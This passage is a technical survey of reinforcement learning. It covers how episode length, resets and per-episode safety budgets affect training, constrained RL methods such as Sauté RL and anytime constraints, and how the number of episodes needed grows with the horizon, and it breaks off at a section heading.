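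Part of this improvement comes from the scoring. The agent loses one point per step, so one that never leaves the valley scores −200 under the shortest limit and −10,000 under the longest. The limit also helps the agent learn. Patterson and colleagues compare a cut-off to picking up a robot that is stuck in a corner and putting it somewhere it can learn. Zhou and colleagues, who tested their agents in separate episodes without resets, saw no gain in the standard valley, which suggests that scoring explains much of the difference. However, they used a different algorithm, so the comparison is indirect.

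Patterson and colleagues advise a large cut-off on episode length, but one below the total number of training steps, so that a single unlucky episode can't take up the whole run. They also recommend plotting performance against steps rather than episodes. Plotting against episodes makes an agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode appear to have had no more experience than one that finished in 100 steps.

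On real equipment, each extra step also takes time. In *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics*, Richtmann, Schmiesing and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to steer a laser beam into an optical fibre by tilting two mirrors with four motors. An episode ended when enough light entered the fibre, when almost none did, or at a step limit. Before using the real equipment, they tried limits from 5 to 50 steps in a simplified simulation, with at least five training runs for each. With longer episodes, the agent was more likely to reach the target but also more likely to lose the beam. Beyond 30 steps the gain was small, so they chose 30.

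The simulation doesn't show how much of that gain came from better exploration, since a longer attempt also has more time to succeed. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on the optical table, where the motors were far less precise. Each step there took about a second, and training the agent to couple 90 per cent of the light took nearly four days. In tests, the agent could still succeed after running out of time, because the researchers reset the equipment and let it try again until it reached the target.

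### Staggered resets

Simulators often run thousands of copies of an environment at once, and then the timing of resets matters as well as their frequency. PPO, for example, collects a few steps from every copy, updates the policy and discards the data. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, each update uses 25 steps from each copy, and all copies start together. The first update uses only steps 1 to 25, the second only steps 26 to 50, and so on until every copy resets after the fourth. The agent visits the whole task but learns from only a quarter of it at a time, and may forget the beginning while it learns the end.

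Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by starting groups of copies at different points in the episode. In the example, a quarter of the copies would begin at step 1, a quarter at step 26, and so on, after a warm-up that moves each group to its starting step. Every update then covers the whole task, while episode length stays the same.

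Staggering kept performance high in the first test, a simple chain of levels, each with its own correct action. Without it, performance fell as the task grew longer relative to the data used per update, and as the starting level became more predictable. On simulated robots, with ten runs per method, staggering made learning faster and more reliable on tasks such as stacking cubes and pushing a block into place.

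Staggering the copies made no clear difference to a humanoid learning to walk. Bharthulwar and colleagues attribute this to falls, which end episodes at unpredictable moments and so stagger the copies anyway. Staggering helped most when there were many copies. On the cube-stacking task, ordinary PPO stopped getting faster beyond about 1,000 copies, while the staggered version continued to gain beyond 6,000. Extra copies add little new information when they are all at the same stage.

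### The cost of a reset

Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, but on real equipment someone or something has to put the environment back. Richtmann and colleagues used a reset program guided by the measured light, because the motors missed stored positions by an unpredictable amount and so could not be relied on to restore the mirrors alone. If there was plenty of light, the program moved the motors at random until the light fell below a randomly chosen level. If there was too little, it reversed the last action and then moved one motor at a time towards more light. If there was almost none, and every ten episodes regardless of the light, it first went back to the stored positions and searched from there.

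Many tasks have no program to reset the environment, so a person has to do it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent learn to do the reset. The agent trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to the starting state. A person steps in only if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row.

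The reset policy also decides when to stop the forward one. Before each action $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm looks up $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, its estimate of the reward the reset policy would earn if the agent took that action. If the reset reward is 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of getting back. The forward policy may act only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}.$$

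If the agent is about to do something it hasn't learned to undo, the algorithm blocks the action and the reset policy takes over, which ends the episode. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more states, so the forward policy can go further.

A higher threshold $Q_{\min}$ makes the agent more cautious. In a small grid with squares the agent couldn't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. Eysenbach and colleagues used several estimates of $Q_{\text{reset}}$ to allow for uncertainty. On the grid, the agent explored efficiently under an optimistic rule, which stopped it only if all the estimates were below $Q_{\min}$. A pessimistic rule, which stopped it if any estimate was below $Q_{\min}$, could prevent it from ever solving the task. On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little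 difference.

An arm pushing a puck reached the same reward as an ordinary agent with half as many manual resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck after falling off. Allowing more attempts before each manual reset reduced the number of resets further. With one attempt, the puck-pushing arm used 64 per cent fewer than the ordinary method would have. Allowing four attempts cut resets by a further factor of 2.5, but the arm's reward fell by up to a quarter, because it learns nothing while it keeps trying after losing the puck.

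Resets can be useful even when no mistake is permanent. In one task, the agent had to swing a ball into a cup. An agent without resets learned to keep the ball in the cup once it was there, which earned full reward, so it never practised catching it from below. An agent with a reset policy took the ball out after each success and learned to catch it. In the corridor with a wall, by contrast, the agent gained most from running without resets.

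These results come from simulations, with ten runs per setting on the grid and five on the simulated robots. The robot figures are medians over only the runs that solved the task. The method can't prevent the first accidents, because the agent learns that a state is irreversible only after reaching it or a similar one. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although replacing a broken glass costs more than retrieving a block.

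### Later work on reset-free learning

According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), later methods commonly use a learned reset or undo policy, a planned sequence of starting states, or tasks that undo one another. One such pair of tasks is putting a cube on a tray and taking it off. Gupta and colleagues used tasks that undo one another to train a robot hand for more than 60 hours without human resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset program. One program finds a graphics card in a computer's motherboard, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position so the robot can practise inserting it again.

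The agent's value estimates have to account for the time recovery takes. If a racing car hits a wall and drives back to the track, treating the collision as a termination ignores all later reward, while treating it as a truncation includes that reward but ignores the delay. *ReBound* (2026) uses the value of the state after recovery, discounted by the time the recovery took. With a discount factor of 0.99, a recovery of 100 steps multiplies that value by about 0.37.

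Learned resets have not worked everywhere. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two large pretrained models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. Each task gave the arm 80 steps to put an object on a tray or plate, and several tasks shared a table. The researchers compared resetting the table before every task, every 320 steps and every 2,560 steps. As resets became less frequent, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 65 per cent to 37 and then to 0, while SpatialVLA's fell from 65 to 25 and then to 2. Without resets, objects drifted apart and eventually out of reach, after which no action could earn a reward.

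Wu and colleagues then compared ways to use fewer resets:

- Returning only the arm to its usual position between tasks, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points at the 320-step interval and by 10 at the longest. They kept this step in all later experiments.
- Resetting the table every 320 steps early in training and every 2,560 later gave 40 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the long interval throughout. Some training schemes for language-model agents lengthen episodes in a similar way.
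- Adding a reset whenever an object fell off the table or moved out of reach gave 64 per cent.
- Training the model to move objects back itself did no better than periodic resets alone. The model found this as hard to learn as the original tasks, and it could still lose objects while practising.

Resetting only hopeless scenes also did best when every method was allowed 1,000 resets. But the program that recognised such scenes read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, and a real robot would have to work them out from its cameras.

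Models trained with a reset every 320 steps also did better on unfamiliar arrangements than those trained for the same number of steps with a reset every 80. When objects were touching or close together, SpatialVLA succeeded 64 per cent of the time instead of 55, and OpenVLA 59 instead of 55. Each reset put the objects in some of 16 fixed positions, whereas the robot left them all over the table. So frequent resets make experience more varied only if the starting states vary.

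On real robots, even an attempt that needs no human help takes time and wears out the motors. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded both for a cheap robot arm that moved a cube onto a tray and back. The arm's policies were fixed, so the study did not measure what it would learn from practice. In the first ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 56 per cent of the time the policies were running. Near the end, the arm failed twice from the same position, and its program would have kept repeating the 48-second attempt.

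Telrandhe and Sharma tested an obvious remedy, asking for help after two failures in a row, against the original program over 51 minutes of robot time. The rule saved no time, and the robot asked for help twice as often per success. An attempt straight after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other. With only five sessions, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit. If a robot is stuck, like the agent in the pit, every further attempt is wasted, so the right number of retries depends on how often a failure means that the robot can't recover.

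## How does episode length change what a budget allows?

Suppose a robot can go slowly or fast at each step. A slow step earns a reward of 0.4 and carries no risk. A fast step earns 1 but has a 10 per cent chance of a collision, after which the robot carries on. The operator allows an average of 5 collisions per episode, which is enough for 50 fast steps. In an episode of $H$ steps, with $H$ at least 50, the robot can earn at most

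$$50\times 1+(H-50)\times 0.4=30+0.4H.$$

With 50 steps, the agent can go fast all the time and earn 50. With 100 steps, it can go fast half the time and earn 70. With 200 steps, it can go fast a quarter of the time and earn 110. The total rises with episode length, but the reward per step falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.55.

The same budget therefore gives a different level of safety at each episode length. Over 1,000 steps, the robot has about 100 collisions if episodes last 50 steps, 50 if they last 100 and 25 if they last 200. If a designer halves the time limit so that a stuck agent restarts sooner, without changing the budget, the agent may collide twice as often per hour. If the designer doubles the limit to help the agent explore further, it may collide only half as often. To keep the collision rate the same, the designer has to change the budget in proportion to the episode length.

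### Kinds of budget

If the robot takes 50 fast steps in every episode, it meets the budget on average but has more than 5 collisions in about 38 per cent of episodes. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes three kinds of limit on the total cost of an episode, $C$:

- An expectation constraint limits the average, $\mathbb{E}[C]\le b$.
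- A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over budget, $\Pr(C>b)\le\delta$.
- An almost-sure constraint applies to every episode, $\Pr(C\le b)=1$.

Each kind has an anytime version, in which the limit applies to the running total after every step. This matters only if the total can fall. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car's fuel, with refuelling as a negative cost. If a car with a 50-litre tank burns 80 litres and then takes on 50, its final total is only 30 litres, but it would have run out of fuel before refuelling. Other budgets cover all of training or limit the average cost per step.

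The most reward the robot can earn per episode depends on which limit applies, and on whether it can count its collisions:

| Limit | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 collisions on average | 50 | 70 | 110 |
| 5 in every episode, robot counts | 45.0 | 69.8 | 110.0 |
| 5 in every episode, robot doesn't count | 23 | 43 | 83 |
| 0.05 per step on average | 35 | 70 | 140 |

A robot that counts its collisions can go fast until the fifth and slowly from then on. In a 100-step episode, this keeps it within the limit every time and lowers its reward by only 0.2. A robot that doesn't count has to allow for a collision on every fast step, so it can take only five fast steps. The strict limit lowers the counting robot's reward more in 50-step episodes, because many of them end with part of the allowance unused, and the robot can't carry it over to other episodes.

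A chance constraint limits how often episodes go over the limit, regardless of how far over they go. Suppose the operator allows more than 5 collisions in 5 per cent of episodes. In one 100-step episode out of 20, the robot could go fast throughout and have 10 collisions on average. In the others, it could stop going fast after the fifth collision. It would earn an average of 71.3 per episode and have an average of 5.2 collisions, which is more than the original budget allows.

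A limit on the rate per step means the same thing at every episode length, and it also suits tasks that never end. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study such tasks in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. Their agent works without resets, and the limit applies to its long-run average cost. They note that a limit on discounted cost doesn't necessarily enforce the same limit on the long-run average. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a steady rate of 0.05 collisions per step gives a discounted total of 5. A robot that goes slowly for 69 steps without collisions, then goes fast and averages 0.1 collisions per step from then on, has the same discounted total but twice the long-run rate.

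### How a small risk adds up

A fixed risk per step also leads to very different outcomes in short and long episodes. If each step carries a probability $p$ of an accident, independently of the others, the chance of completing $H$ steps without one is

$$(1-p)^H\approx e^{-pH}.$$

If an agent has a 0.1 per cent risk of failure per step, its chance of completing an episode safely is about 90 per cent over 100 steps, 37 per cent over 1,000 and one in 22,000 over 10,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, it has to reduce its risk to about 0.01 per cent per step.

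A lower risk is also harder to confirm. To rule out an accident risk of 0.1 per cent per step with 95 per cent confidence, the agent needs about 3,000 steps without an accident. For 0.01 per cent, it needs about 30,000. Making the episode ten times longer while keeping the same chance of an accident per episode therefore requires about ten times as many accident-free steps.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that steps are independent. If accidents came only from a loose wheel, and one episode in ten started with one, at least 90 per cent of episodes would have no accidents, however long they lasted. Most real tasks probably have both kinds of risk.

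### Remaining budget and remaining time

When the limit applies to every episode, the robot has to know how many collisions it has left, and it may also need to know how much time is left. Suppose each step is equally likely to fall on a clear stretch of road, where going fast carries a 5 per cent risk of a collision, or on a busy one, where the risk is 20 per cent. The robot can see which it is before choosing its speed.

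On a busy stretch, going fast earns an extra 0.6 but has a 20 per cent chance of using up one of the remaining collisions. It is worthwhile only if

$$0.6>0.2\,D,$$

where $D$ is the extra reward that the robot could earn over the later steps by having that collision still in hand. So $D$ must be below 3. When the robot has one collision left, $D$ is 2.9 if seven more steps follow and 3.2 if eight do. The robot should therefore go fast on busy stretches only in the last 8 steps of the episode. With two collisions left, it can start doing so 22 steps from the end. Before that, it should save its collisions for clear stretches, where each one buys four times as many fast steps on average.

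In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a program divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to limit how much the next action can use. It lowers this limit in dense or changing traffic and replaces any action that would exceed it.

In four simulated driving tasks, adding the rule to the policy cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The guarantee holds only if the cost estimates are accurate and every step offers an action that fits within the budget.

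Spreading the budget evenly can be too cautious, though. If the original robot counts a fast step as 0.1 collisions, the rule keeps it slow for the first half of a 100-step episode, because it has 5 collisions left for more than 50 steps. It earns less than 65 in total, compared with 69.8 for going fast until the fifth collision.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, let the agent learn how to spend its budget. They add the fraction of the budget left, $z$, to what the agent observes. It starts at 1 and, without discounting, changes after each step by

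$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{b},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the step and $b$ is the budget. While $z$ is at least 0, the agent receives its normal reward. Once $z$ is negative, it receives a fixed penalty at every step instead. Since only the environment changes, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent.

Sootla and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it, the best policy for the altered problem is also the best one that stays within the budget in every episode. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. The optimal value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, but no particular penalty is certain to be large enough. In their experiments, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced overruns, but penalties of 10,000 or more led to new ones, which they attribute to numerical problems in training.

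In a first test, the agent had to swing up a pendulum while limiting the time it spent near an unsafe angle. With each of three learning algorithms, the agents stayed within the budget in every test episode. Agents trained with Lagrangian methods or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the average budget into each policy update, exceeded it in some episodes. Each method had five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. With no overruns in 500 episodes, the true overrun rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent, but it may not be zero.

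On a harder task with two linked pendulums, the Lagrangian and CPO agents met the budget on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from their own agent's observations, it became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did the task worse. The robot that can't count its collisions has the same problem. On the single pendulum, removing this information did little harm, because every episode started in nearly the same position and so used up the budget at a similar pace.

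The results were more mixed in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. A few episodes still went over budget, and average task performance was lower than with the Lagrangian method. On the double pendulum, training with random starting budgets between 5 and 100 produced a single policy that worked for a range of budgets.

Sauté RL does not prevent overruns during training, and each additional budget adds a number to the state. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a limit on every episode can cause problems for dynamic programming (the step-by-step calculation of values) and probably for deep reinforcement learning too. Sauté RL also leaves the time remaining out of the state, because its theory assumes an endless, discounted task. For an episode with a real deadline, the designer would have to add a clock, as Pardo and colleagues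 did for tasks without a budget.

A finite penalty can also be useful in itself. Yu and colleagues add the running total of violations to the state but use a penalty that grows with the overrun, up to a fixed maximum per unit of further cost. The agent can recover the lost reward by incurring less cost later. This suits a limit on the long-run average, since the agent may exceed it for a while and then compensate. Sauté RL instead aims to rule out overruns altogether.

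It is less clear whether an agent with an average budget needs to track how much of it has been used. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues that it often does. In one example, a robot can take either of two routes through a hazardous area, and the routes cross on the way to the goal. Both routes stay within the budget, but switching routes at the crossing would exceed it, so the robot has to take into account which route it took there.

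This argument holds for a strict limit. With an average budget, however, McMahan and Zhu point out that some optimal policy depends only on the state and the step, provided it can randomise. Adding the remaining budget to the policy's inputs may still make a good policy easier to learn, but experiments would have to test this.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the remaining budget to rule out actions before the agent chooses. They first estimate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost from the current step onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as carefully as possible. If $\delta$ is the remaining allowance, the agent may take the action only if

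$$Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta.$$

The agent learns to choose the most rewarding of the actions that pass this test. The cost estimates don't depend on the reward or on the policy being trained, so this method doesn't need to adjust a multiplier repeatedly, as a Lagrangian method does.

The agent can subtract each cost from its allowance as it occurs if nothing in the environment is random, but this can fail when chance is involved. Suppose the fast-and-slow robot has an average budget of half a collision per episode. A fast step has an expected cost of 0.1, so the remaining allowance covers it until the first collision. In a 100-step episode, the robot almost always has that collision, so it averages about one per episode, twice its budget.

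Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update, which without discounting is

$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\delta-Q_C^*(s,a).$$

Here $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state, $s'$. The agent carries over whatever it had to spare, $\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)$, and adds $V_C^*(s')$. If it happens to land in a state where high costs are unavoidable, its allowance rises to cover them. For the robot, each fast step reduces the allowance by 0.1, whether or not there is a collision. With a budget of 0.5 collisions, it stops after five fast steps.

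This update guarantees only that the expected cost stays within the budget. With the original budget of 5 collisions, the robot would take 50 fast steps and exceed the budget in 38 per cent of episodes. The rule can also exclude policies that meet the budget on average. On a small grid with random movement, where the researchers could calculate the best policy exactly, their method earned slightly less reward than that policy, and the gap closed as the movement became more predictable.

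They also tested the method on 38 tasks in which the agent learns only from recorded data. Its average cost was 57 to 81 per cent of the budget across the three groups of tasks. A rival method, CAPS, also stayed within the budget in each group but earned less reward, especially on the driving tasks, where its normalised score was 0.38 compared with 0.69 for the new method. In a ship-navigation task based on recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait, the new method succeeded 88 per cent of the time and CAPS 73 per cent, but CAPS came too close to other ships slightly less often, with a rate of 0.23 compared with 0.26. The rate for the recorded human voyages was 0.30.

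### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu study the strictest kind of limit, which the running total of costs must not exceed at any step of any episode. They use a two-step example to show how badly an agent can do if it ignores past costs. The first step costs either nothing or the whole budget $b$, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can do nothing or take an action that earns a reward of $x$ and costs $b$.

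An agent that remembers the first cost takes the action only if that cost was zero, and so earns $x/2$ on average. An agent that doesn't remember it must always do nothing and earns 0. The loss from not remembering is therefore $x/2$ on average, which can be as large as we like because we can choose any $x$.

Training with an average budget doesn't solve the problem. The best policy for an average budget of $b$ takes the action half the time. Its expected cost is $b/2+b/2=b$, but it spends $2b$ in a quarter of episodes. To stop these overruns, the designer would have to cut the average budget to $b/2$, and then the policy could never take the action.

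McMahan and Zhu prove that the agent needs to remember only the running total of its costs, not their full history, and never needs to randomise. A planner can therefore treat each combination of state and running total as a separate state and allow only actions whose highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can solve the resulting problem. The robot with a limit of 5 collisions has only six possible totals at each step, or about 600 combinations of step and total in an episode of 100 steps.

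Costs that are not whole numbers can make the problem much larger. If each step offers a choice between no cost and an arbitrary amount, the number of possible totals can double at every step, reaching 32,768 after 15 steps. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took around a minute for episodes of that length.

No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because the problem includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the bag's capacity is the budget. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard, even with one state and two actions. With two budgets, just finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard.

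McMahan and Zhu's approximation rounds each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$. Over $H$ steps, the rounding errors total at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy's total cost never exceeds $b+\varepsilon$, and its reward is at least that of the best policy that stays within $b$. Longer episodes require finer rounding. With one budget and only positive costs, the bound on computing time grows with $H^3$, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by eight. On random knapsack problems with 100 steps and a permitted overspend of 10 per cent, the program took about two seconds. The method is efficient only if no single cost is extremely large compared with the budget or the size of the problem.

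If the agent must never exceed $b$, the planner can use a budget of $b-\varepsilon$ instead. The policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy for the smaller budget, but that may be far less than the best for $b$. For example, if the only useful action uses exactly $b$, the smaller budget rules it out. In tests with up to 50 steps, however, the strict and relaxed versions earned almost the same reward.

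*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) removed this weakness for a single budget by rounding rewards instead of costs. The algorithm finds the lowest cost at which the agent can reach each level of reward, then picks the highest level whose cost fits the budget. Rounding affects only the reward, so the policy keeps strictly to the budget and its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The algorithm is efficient if the rewards are not too large. The bound on its computing time grows as $H^7$, so doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies the bound by 128.

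McMahan's 2025 algorithm extends approximation to chance constraints, several budgets at once, and combinations of different kinds of constraint. For any fixed number of budgets, it finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy within those budgets and exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$. For a chance constraint, the permitted probability of going over also rises by $\varepsilon$. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can avoid this overspending in every case.

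Both of McMahan's algorithms calculate a policy for an environment whose workings are known. McMahan and Zhu's method can also learn from experience, but they leave open how an agent could keep to an anytime limit while learning.

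## How does the number of episodes needed grow with episode length?

McMahan's algorithms plan in an environment whose workings they are given. An agent that has to discover those workings needs experience too, and researchers measure how much by the sample complexity. Here this is the number of episodes after which the agent can, with high probability, return a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the answer without a budget is about

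$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimistic algorithm needs no more than this, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that no algorithm can manage with fewer in the worst case. Both results leave out constants and logarithms, and both allow the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of moving between states, to change from one step of the episode to the next.

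With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a permitted error of 1, the formula gives 40,000 episodes. With 20 steps it gives 320,000. The formula is useful for comparing episode lengths but not for planning a training run, because the full bound includes a logarithm raised to the fifth power, which would multiply the first figure by more than a million. Actual learning is often much faster than the worst case. The same algorithm has a better guarantee when little reward is available. If the best policy earns only $v^*$ per episode, $H^3$ becomes $H^2v^*$. If $v^*$ is 2 in the 10-step example, the 40,000 episodes fall to 8,000.

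### Where the powers of H come from

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved their bound with a family of problems designed to be hard. In the simplest one, the agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay until some step partway through the episode, such as the middle. When it leaves, it chooses one of $A$ actions and lands in either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or a bad state, which gives none. The two states are equally likely, except that one action, taken at one particular step, leads to the good state slightly more often. Rewards start only after the last step at which the agent can leave, so waiting doesn't reduce the total it can collect.

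The agent has to find the right combination of departure time and action. There are about $HA$ combinations, or about $HSA$ when the problem has more states to choose between. Each episode tests only one combination, which accounts for one power of $H$ in the number of episodes needed.

The other two come from the precision the agent needs. The good state is worth about $H/2$, so raising the chance of reaching it by $2\varepsilon/H$ adds about $\varepsilon$ in reward. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability $0.5+p$ takes roughly $1/p^2$ tosses, which here is proportional to $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 steps and an error of 5, the agent must detect a difference of 0.1 and needs about 100 tries per combination. With 200 steps and the same error, it must detect a difference of 0.05 and needs about 400 tries for each of twice as many combinations, so the total is eight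 times as large.

If the dynamics are the same at every step, the agent doesn't have to learn them separately for each step, and the lower bound is $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang and colleagues point out that the order of the bound stays the same even with a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state at any step, so in the worst case $H^3$ reflects how many quantities the agent must estimate and how precisely, rather than the difficulty of reaching particular states.

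### Are long tasks inherently harder?

Part of the growth with $H$ comes from the units in which error is measured. An error of 1 point is 10 per cent of the maximum reward in a ten-step episode, but only 0.1 per cent of the maximum in a 1,000-step episode. If we rescale the rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, and measure $\varepsilon$ on that scale, $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $H/\varepsilon^2$. With fixed dynamics, $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the lower bound is $SA/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for a contextual bandit, a task in which the agent sees a state, takes one action and is finished.

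Jiang and Agarwal questioned this result in *Open Problem* (2018). Because people find long-horizon problems hard, they suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty. Most analyses capped the reward at $1/H$ per step, which excludes tasks that give a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the kind usually thought difficult. Many bounds also had a further term, such as $S^2AH/\varepsilon$, which is much larger than $SA/\varepsilon^2$ unless the permitted error is far below $1/H$. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020), Zhang, Ji and Du describe the conjecture as a lower bound of about $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when only the total reward is limited, even with fixed dynamics.

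Wang and colleagues refuted it in 2020 with an algorithm whose sample complexity grows only with powers of $\log H$. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) explain how it works in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm reuses episodes collected with one policy to evaluate others, so the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The candidates come from a fine grid of possible environments. With the number of states and actions fixed, the size of the grid grows as a power of $H$, so its logarithm grows as $\log H$. The full bound contains $\log^3H$, and raising $H$ from 1,000 to a million multiplies that factor by 8. However, the algorithm's computing time is exponential.

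Later papers made the algorithm efficient and then removed the logarithm. All the results below assume fixed dynamics and non-negative rewards that add up to at most 1 per episode:

| Result | Episodes needed, leaving out other logarithms | Growth with $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$ | powers of $\log H$ |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | $SA/\varepsilon^2+S^2A/\varepsilon$ | $\log H$ |
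| Li and colleagues (2021) | $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ | none |
| Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* | $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* | $SA/\varepsilon^2+S^8A^3/\varepsilon$ | none |

The last logarithm was hard to remove because the best policy depends on the number of steps left even when the environment doesn't change over time, as in the Last Moment problem. Each state's value also depends on the steps left, so the agent's estimates have to be accurate for all $H$ sets of values at once. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that, with non-negative rewards, a state's value never falls as the time left increases. Suppose there are 10 states and we round every value down to a multiple of 0.01. Each value can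 then rise at most 100 times as the time left increases, so there are at most 1,001 different sets of rounded values, however long the episode. Their proof uses a more careful form of this rounding.

The 2026 bound matches the contextual bandit's up to logarithms when the error is small, but it is enormous for ordinary errors. With 10 states, 4 actions and an error of 0.1, its second term is 64 billion episodes, while the 2020 bound is about 8,000 times $\log H$. By these formulas, the older bound is lower unless $H$ has millions of digits. The newer result therefore settles a theoretical question, while the practical gain came earlier, when the dependence on episode length fell from $H$ to $\log H$.

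A horizon-free bound applies to the number of episodes, not the number of steps. If episodes become twice as long and their number stays the same, the agent takes twice as many steps.

These results require fixed dynamics. If the transition probabilities can change at every step, the agent has to learn about each state separately for each step, which is like having $SH$ states. The lower bound is then $SAH/\varepsilon^2$, the growth Jiang and Agarwal expected. The results also require a known time limit. For tasks that end only when the agent reaches a goal, *Reaching Goals is Hard* (2022) proves that no algorithm can have fully horizon-free regret under general costs without prior knowledge of how long the best policy takes. For linear models, which describe states by their features to handle very large numbers of them, *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous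 Linear MDPs* (2026) lists an efficient horizon-free algorithm as an open problem, even with fixed dynamics.

### Adding a budget

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes two standards for the policy an algorithm returns. Both require the policy's expected reward to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the budget allows. Relaxed feasibility lets the policy's expected cost exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

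Liu and colleagues proved bounds for both standards when the agent has to learn from whole episodes. They assume one budget on average cost per episode, rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, and dynamics that may change from step to step. With $\varepsilon$ back on the original scale, the numbers of episodes are about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)},$$

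where $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, the largest slack that any policy achieves.

The relaxed bound is the same as the bound for tasks without a budget. No algorithm can improve on it in general, because a task without a budget is equivalent to one whose budget is too large to matter.

The strict bound is larger because the agent has to leave a margin for error, and the margin has to be small. Suppose the agent aims for a budget of $b-\Delta$ instead of $b$. One way to meet it is to follow the best policy most of the time and the most frugal policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. This saves at least $\Delta$ in expected cost, since the frugal policy costs $\zeta$ less than the budget. It loses at most $H$ in reward in each of those episodes, or $H\Delta/\zeta$ on average. To keep that loss below $\varepsilon/2$, Liu and colleagues set

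$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

The agent's cost estimates must now be accurate to within $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\Delta$ in the relaxed bound gives $4SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which equals the strict bound except for the constant.

Suppose the fast-and-slow robot has 100 steps per episode, a budget of 5 collisions on average and a permitted error of 1. Going slowly throughout causes no collisions, so $\zeta=5$ and the margin is 0.025 collisions. The strict bound is $H^2/\zeta^2=400$ times the relaxed one. If the robot averaged 4.9 collisions per episode even at its slowest, $\zeta$ would be 0.1 and the ratio would be a million.

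### How the algorithm works

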